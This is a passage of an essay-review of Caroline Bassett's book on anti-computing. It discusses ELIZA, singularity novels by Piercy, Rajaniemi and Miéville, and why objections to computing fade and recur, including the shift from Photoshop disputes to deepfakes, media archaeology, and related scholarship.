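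The point about the role is convincing. If Weizenbaum had written a script for a railway booking clerk, his secretary would hardly have wanted privacy. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that he never intended ELIZA as a chatbot, but this doesn't weaken Bassett's argument, which is about what users did with it.

The thought experiment is weaker. People also tell stories to their diaries, but that doesn't show that paper is in conflict with itself. Bassett mentions students at MIT who told the psychologist Sherry Turkle that they liked talking to a machine, but she has no evidence that they understood themselves better afterwards. Her late date for ELIZA also leads her to connect the program's launch with the quarrel over Skinner's *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*, which appeared in 1971. That quarrel could have influenced Weizenbaum's book, but not the program, which he had already described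 in 1966.

Bassett's separate article, *The computational therapeutic*, treats ELIZA as "a history of the present". It connects automatic therapy with the prompts and nudges that companies and governments now use to steer behaviour. This account is gloomier than the book's, because the nudges draw much more on Skinner than on Rogers.

In the closing chapter, Bassett puts Weizenbaum in the category of livelier machines, alongside Meredith Broussard, as another sceptic about AI's promises. This classification covers only his first claim. His second seems to belong under standardisation, although she doesn't place him there.

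### Novels about the singularity

The singularity is a predicted moment when technology either changes what human beings are or produces machines that surpass them. Some enthusiasts hope for improved bodies, and others hope to do without bodies by uploading their minds to computers. Bassett notices that when well-known scientists warn that humanity may be at stake, most people oddly carry on as before, because they don't really believe it and so don't really care. She thinks science fiction can make people take such futures seriously, because readers of a novel don't need to believe in an artificial person to care what happens to him.

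Piercy wrote *Body of Glass* in the early 1990s as a reply to cyberpunk, science fiction in which hackers roam computer networks. The best-known example is William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), whose hero loses his access to the network and is left with only his body, or "meat". Piercy, who names Gibson in her acknowledgements, thought cyberspace, as writers then imagined it, reflected masculine interests, and she included home life as well as a network in her own imagined future. Bassett concedes that Gibson never chose between the body and the virtual world, though many of his readers did.

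Piercy's main artificial character is Yod, a cyborg built to defend a small free community. He is stronger and faster than a human and has a human lover, but his maker can order him to kill or to destroy himself. The community prides itself on giving every member a voice. If it paid Yod wages, it would be admitting that he was a citizen and could no longer simply order him to fight. He dies by his own choice and makes sure that his series dies with him. He leaves a message in favour of improved humans and against living robots.

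Bassett concludes that Piercy, like Yod, "prefers the flesh" and is in this sense anti-computational. But in Bassett's own account, Yod's life is impossible because somebody owns him, not because he has circuits, and he might have done very well if the community had freed him. Piercy is also sympathetic to characters who have added machinery to their bodies. Piercy rejects the dream of escaping the body and objects to making people as property, but neither is quite an objection to computers.

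Rajaniemi, a Finnish mathematician who writes in English, published three novels between 2010 and 2014, beginning with *The Quantum Thief*. They are set long after the singularity, when a power called the Sobornost collects and copies billions of uploaded minds, which it calls "gogols" after the author of *Dead Souls*. The Sobornost considers physical matter unclean, which explains the chapter's title, "Those in love with quantum filth". Its chief opponent is a thief, Jean le Flambeur, who survives by doing things nobody has calculated in advance.

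Bassett reads the trilogy as both a defence of the body and a story about debt. An uploaded mind gives up its freedom for a kind of immortality. A copy owes its existence to whoever made it, and because it never dies, the debt never ends. Ownership is again the main evil, and the side opposing it is not old-fashioned, since it includes a society of gamers whose shared technology nudges their desires. But the body matters more here than it does in Piercy, because anyone who can copy minds can own many of them, and a body at least makes a person harder to duplicate.

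Bassett also discusses China Miéville's *Embassytown* (2011), in which aliens who can speak only of what exists learn metaphor from humans. As they learn it, the story's one artificial person, Ershul, gradually falls silent. Bassett takes this as a preference for human language, which can say things that aren't yet true, over computer code.

In her opening chapter, Bassett sorts the cases by emotion. She associates Leavis with anger, Weizenbaum with revelation, and the singularity novel with joy, because its protagonist celebrates having a body. She doesn't assign the novels to any of her eight forms. The obvious inference is that they belong under livelier machines, and the worry about who owns Yod and the gogols would fit under control.

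### Can a novel be dissent?

Bassett lists both fiction and campaigns among the ways anti-computing appears, and her definition is wide enough for both, but they do different things. Harvey Matusow asked people to join his society and spoil their punched cards. Weizenbaum asked his colleagues to keep computers out of certain kinds of work, and they could agree or refuse. Piercy's readers could feel sorry for Yod without changing how they used computers.

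Novelists also decide how their stories end, whereas campaigners face opponents who can answer back. Ershul falls silent because Miéville wrote it that way. That may show what he values, but it isn't evidence about machines.

Fiction may have more effect on what people can imagine. In 2013 Bassett, Georgina Voss and Ed Steinmueller traced ideas about the singularity across the web, from the sites of science-fiction authors to those on popular science, alternative beliefs and singularity organisations. They found that science fiction helped shape how people discussed the subject. This is good evidence that ideas from such stories spread, but much of the discussion was among people excited by the singularity, and the study doesn't show that Piercy or Rajaniemi turned anyone against uploading.

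Bassett admits that she chose novels that value matter and the human body, and that she was "perhaps treasure hunting". She defends this by saying that other people search science fiction for stories that endorse the future technology companies are selling. This is a fair reply to them, since a few good counterexamples are enough to show that science fiction isn't uniformly enthusiastic about machines. But her selection can't show how many science-fiction writers have doubts about them.

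## Why does the book say dissent is forgotten and returns, and how has it been received?

Bassett thinks people forget old objections to computers because the machines, the companies that sell them and the wider economy keep attention on the present. The objections come back when something makes them relevant again. By then the objections have usually changed, and the people who raise them tend to believe these objections are new.

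She calls this habit presentism, and she finds it among critics of computing as well as promoters. After 2010, many people treated the political harm done by social media as a completely new problem. Critics of state surveillance after Edward Snowden's leaks talked about "big data", a name that suggests something unprecedented. Other writers and artists called themselves "postdigital" because digital technology no longer excited them, and then presented their boredom as new.

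All of these complaints had precedents. Edmund Berkeley, who edited one of the first computer magazines, lost his enthusiasm for a fully computerised society and changed the magazine's title from *Computers and Automation* to *Computers and People*. People who worry today that AI is dehumanising rarely mention him.

### Why people forget

Bassett begins with how computers work. A universal machine can run any program, but it has to drop one to run the next, which she describes as a kind of forgetting. Interfaces also hide what the machine is doing. Someone typing a letter doesn't think about the code behind the screen, and designers have long considered an interface successful when people feel they are touching the thing itself.

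Companies then use forgetting to sell products. An upgrade keeps enough of the old version for customers to go on using it, while companies advertise only what has changed. The tablet, for example, was between a computer and a smartphone, but companies sold it as a new category.

Bassett takes the economic part of the explanation from the historian Ellen Meiksins Wood, who argued that capitalism began when people could no longer choose whether to take part in markets. Bassett thinks computing has become compulsory in a similar way. People can choose between phones, but they can't easily choose a life without computers, and the largest companies buy up inventive rivals and close down open systems. After a while, the computers on sale look like the only ones anybody could have made. Bassett distinguishes this compulsion from technological determinism, since an arrangement can be compulsory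 without having been inevitable.

Bassett's most familiar example is automated passport gates. She asks readers whether they once objected to the gates on principle, and whether they remember when or why they stopped. Many probably don't remember. Nobody had to persuade them to use the gates, because the gates were already there and the queue was shorter.

The economic explanation is much more convincing than the one about machines. Clearing a computer's working memory doesn't make its user forget a protest. Computers also store things, and a search engine can find a forgotten campaign in seconds. Bassett distinguishes storage from working memory, and she is cautious about the effect on people, writing only that the result "might be an amnesiac condition".

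There are also more ordinary explanations for the forgetting. Matusow's campaign faded as office workers got used to computers, and the cybernation scare faded as unemployment fell. People also forget old arguments about roads and food additives. Bassett would have to compare computing with another technology to show that it makes people especially forgetful, and she doesn't do this when she sets out the theory.

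Bassett's best evidence against the dull explanations is the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act, a British surveillance law. In the early 2000s it met wide opposition from liberals, radicals and much of the mainstream press. Later governments introduced what many people regarded as an extension of its powers, which caused far less public debate. The original problem had not gone away, so people had apparently stopped objecting for some other reason, perhaps because they had forgotten it or perhaps because they had given up.

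### Why objections return

Bassett takes her account of how dissent returns from Valerie Traub, a historian of sexuality. Traub noticed that certain ways of understanding bodies and desire disappear for long periods and then matter again, a pattern she calls "cycles of salience". Their meanings return "intermittently and with a difference across time".

Traub wanted to avoid treating a woman who loved women in 1600 as the same kind of person as a modern lesbian, or as so different that the two could not be compared. Bassett has the same difficulty with fears of databases in 1969 and fears of data collection now, which are clearly related but not the same.

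The book argues that an objection fades when the technology behind it becomes ordinary or obsolete, though the underlying problem may remain. A later technology then gives people a reason to raise it again. Some objections do not return. When offices first got computer screens, trade unionists asked for iron aprons to protect pregnant workers. That fear disappeared when screens changed, although the worry about eye strain has come back as a worry about blue light.

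Bassett had been working on this for several years before the book. In January 2017, she gave a paper on the automation fever of the 1960s at a University of Sussex workshop. In the abstract, *The first time as argument*, she asks how old ideas about automation are "revived and re-embedded today".

She and Ben Roberts developed the answer in their article on automation, which contains some of the best evidence that such fears don't arise simply because machines have spread. In June 1955 the magazine *Punch* printed a cartoon of a giant robot labelled "Automation" standing over a factory gate while a worker cowered in a shed. Six years later the United States still had only 5,371 computers, and the military owned 40 per cent of them. Employment in the 1950s was also fairly high. People feared the idea of automation well before most of them could have encountered a computer at work.

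Bassett and Roberts find that hopes recur in the same way. In *Fully Automated Luxury Communism*, Aaron Bastani promises that machines can at last provide the plenty that earlier revolutionaries could not. In *Rise of the Robots*, Martin Ford asks whether the signatories of the Triple Revolution memorandum were wrong or just early, and decides that this time the technology is good enough.

Bassett and Roberts object that writers like these assume they understand technology better than people did in the 1960s, and so lose sight of what those people were arguing about. This is a fair complaint about how Ford uses history. But they also say they care more about why the alarm recurs than about whether it is justified. Ford could still be right, since this alarm may be justified even if the earlier ones were not.

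### From Photoshop to deepfakes

In the 1990s some photographers objected to digital photography and to Photoshop. They thought a photograph on film was evidence, because light from the scene had left a physical trace on the film. Software made it easy to produce a convincing picture without such a trace.

Bassett mentions this dispute only briefly, but her theory suggests how people came to forget it. Editing tools became so common and easy to use that people could alter a picture on a phone without thinking of it as manipulation. Manufacturers sold each new camera on its improvements, and professionals could hardly keep using film once clients expected digital files. The old objection then sounded like a complaint about an obsolete product.

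Deepfakes, realistic AI-generated pictures, videos or recordings of things that never happened, made the question urgent again. People still want a picture to be evidence that something took place, though hardly anybody now minds whether it began on film, and Bassett agrees that the physical trace is no longer the issue. The worry has also spread well beyond photographers, since a deepfake can show almost anyone doing something they never did.

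This fits Traub's idea of return with a difference very well, but it is weaker evidence of forgetting. In a note, Bassett says that experts and the public were still arguing about manipulated images in the 2020s. If they never stopped, nobody had to rediscover the objection. She also does not show that critics of deepfakes took anything from the photographers. Anyone who sees a convincing fake can work out what is wrong with it without having heard of the earlier dispute.

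### Machines, documents and culture

Bassett uses media archaeology to write a history of dissent that disappears and returns. This approach to media history looks for breaks, loops and forgotten objects instead of a line of progress. Its main source is the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who criticised historians in *The Archaeology of Knowledge* for tracing everything back to an origin and describing a smooth development from there. He wanted them to study the breaks, and then to ask which series of events they could legitimately connect. This approach allows Bassett to compare a 1950s blacklist with a modern database without claiming that one led directly to the other.

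Bassett takes the idea of a topos, a stock formula through which people make sense of a new medium, from the media archaeologist Erkki Huhtamo. Bassett and Roberts explain it with one of his examples. Audiences reportedly panicked at the Lumière brothers' 1895 film of a train arriving at a station, much as audiences had about a century earlier at Étienne-Gaspard Robertson's Fantasmagorie. The two shows used different equipment, but the public already had a way of reacting to both. Huhtamo traced the cybernation debate forward to interactive media, whereas Bassett and Roberts trace it to insecure work.

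Bassett disagrees mainly with the German theorist Wolfgang Ernst. Ernst studies hardware instead of the documents that Foucault studied, because he thinks technical media now determine what people can say and know. He also distrusts narrative, because a computer's operations don't follow the order of a story, and a historian who turns them into one loses something important about them.

Bassett accepts that historians need to understand how machines work, but she doesn't treat the hardware as primary. If technology comes before society and shapes it, the technology's origin still has to be explained. She also points out that Ernst's sequence, in which the machine comes first and society follows, is itself linear. Her example is ELIZA, whose role as a therapist mattered to its users as much as its code did.

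This is why she argues that media archaeology should be a form of cultural studies, which examines how people exercise and contest social power through culture. Media archaeologists have often accused cultural studies of discussing images and ideology while ignoring the machines. Bassett concedes that some of it does, but replies that Stuart Hall, one of the field's founders, never limited himself to images. When he studied the panic about "mugging" in Britain, he examined racist talk about crime together with the physical violence that Black people suffered.

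Bassett concludes that media archaeology is "a cultural study – or it is nothing". Her reply to Ernst is good, but this conclusion goes too far. Some media archaeologists rebuild obsolete equipment, and someone who rebuilds an old radio can learn how it worked without learning much about the people who listened to it.

### Roads not taken

In a 2012 review of Jussi Parikka's work, Scott Anthony complained that media archaeologists prize "the 'what if' of roads not taken" over the present and consider it "beneath contempt" to take the mainstream seriously. Bassett discusses the charge because it could apply to her own choice of subjects, such as an ex-informer and his society for abolishing data processing.

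She partly agrees, calling the work of historians who play at "what if" for its own sake "largely uninteresting". But she argues that neglected subjects can also show how something became mainstream and came to seem natural. Parikka wrote a book about insects as media to upset the usual division between media and everything else.

This reply works well for Matusow. His letters and press coverage show that people were already discussing the dangers of databases in 1969, so later governments and companies can't claim they were unforeseeable. But Anthony's complaint about the mainstream has some merit. To explain why people dropped their objections, Bassett needs to know what they liked about computers as well as what made computers hard to avoid. For example, someone who stopped minding passport gates may have forgotten a principle, or may have decided that getting home sooner was worth it.

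### Can a few cases show a pattern?

Bassett quotes the historian Paul Edwards, who said that a complete history of computing would be "beyond the reach of any individual". She is right that every historian therefore has to make what she calls a cut, but a historian who chooses cases because they seem relevant to the present will find that the past resembles it.

Bassett criticises other histories for making computer culture "Californian" and asks of one such account, "Where is the rest of the world here?" The question also applies to her own cases, which are mostly British and American.

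The narrow range matters more because her explanation relies so heavily on capitalism. If selling upgrades and making computers compulsory cause people to forget, then objections should have followed a different pattern in a country without a computer market. Bassett cites Slava Gerovitch's study of Soviet disputes about computing and cybernetics in the early 1950s. A chapter on what happened to those disputes would have tested the theory much better than another chapter on England or the United States.

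A few hand-picked cases can prove that a supposedly new complaint is old, because one clear precedent is enough. But they can't show how often objections return, or why only some do. To find that out, a researcher would have to follow a set of objections across several decades and count the failures, such as the iron aprons, as well as the successes. Bassett says that anti-computing already had "a certain coherence" before she classified it. She may be right, but she chose both the cases and the categories, so their agreement is weak evidence.

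### Reviews and related work

Web searches found no reviews of the book in academic journals, although some may exist, so it is hard to say what media scholars or historians of technology think of it. Several other writers have worked on the same questions and are worth comparing with Bassett, whether or not they were responding to her book.

Accounts differ on whether doubt comes and goes. Histories of AI usually alternate between "summers" of enthusiasm and "winters" of disappointment. Rudolph (2024), in his *Book review of Lindgren, Simon (Ed., 2023). Handbook of critical studies*, summarises a chapter that rejects this pattern and finds continuous doubt and debate since the 1950s. Both accounts could be correct, because specialists may argue for decades while the public notices only from time to time.

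Ballatore and Natale (2023) argue in *Technological failures, controversies and the myth of AI* that controversy has helped to sustain the myth of the thinking machine, because every argument over whether a machine could think keeps people interested in the possibility. This is a more serious problem for Bassett, who expects dissent to unsettle the story of progress. On their view, some dissent helps to keep that story going. The argument seems right about disputes over machine intelligence, but it is much less persuasive about a print worker trying to keep his job, or somebody who wants a false entry removed from a file.

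*The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (Chauvet, 2018) describes a more regular pattern than Bassett does. It starts from the AI claims of 1958 and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's attack on them, and argues that the debate returns every thirty years. A fixed period is easier to test than Bassett's erratic one, but thirty-year intervals from 1958 allow only two returns by 2018, which is very little evidence for a cycle.

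Chauvet's account also includes an objection that faded because engineers built faster computers, so no theory of forgetting is needed to explain its disappearance. Dreyfus doubted that computers would have the time and resources to simulate even the simplest physical process in the brain. By 2018 people rarely made this argument, because they generally assumed that the available computing power exceeded the brain's.

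Dekeyser's *Techno-negative* (2026) is probably the recent book closest in subject to Bassett's. According to its publisher, the University of Minnesota Press, it tells the history of technology through the moments when people rejected machines or tried to undo them. Dekeyser, a human geographer, shares Bassett's dislike of "Luddite" as an insult. In Computer Weekly's *AI interview*, he complains that people who refuse technology are too often reduced to romantics who want to go back in time.

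But Dekeyser stresses how much these people differ. The Luddites and Clodo, a French group that sabotaged computer companies in the early 1980s, opposed particular machines at particular times, for their own reasons. This is a useful warning for anyone looking for recurrence, because two groups can attack the same kind of machine, or even use the same slogan, and want different things. Bassett allows that an objection can change when it returns, but she doesn't say how much it must change to count as a new one.

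Writers also disagree about what people should do. *Synthetic media and computational capitalism* (2025) recommends redirecting computer systems towards democratic uses, so that people resist "by working through, rather than against, computational systems". Bassett mostly leaves such reuse out of anti-computing, though the 2025 paper shares her worry that businesses will absorb it. The actions the paper lists range from coordinated strikes against platforms to disrupting data centres, and the last is hard to describe as working through the system.

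Bassett told CRASSH that advances in AI and changes in world politics were together increasing disenchantment with platforms. She said new forms of anti-computing were forming around machine learning, and that they responded to new developments but also echoed earlier forms. If her theory is right, people will get used to machine learning and many of the current objections will fade before anyone has answered them, though the theory can't predict when.
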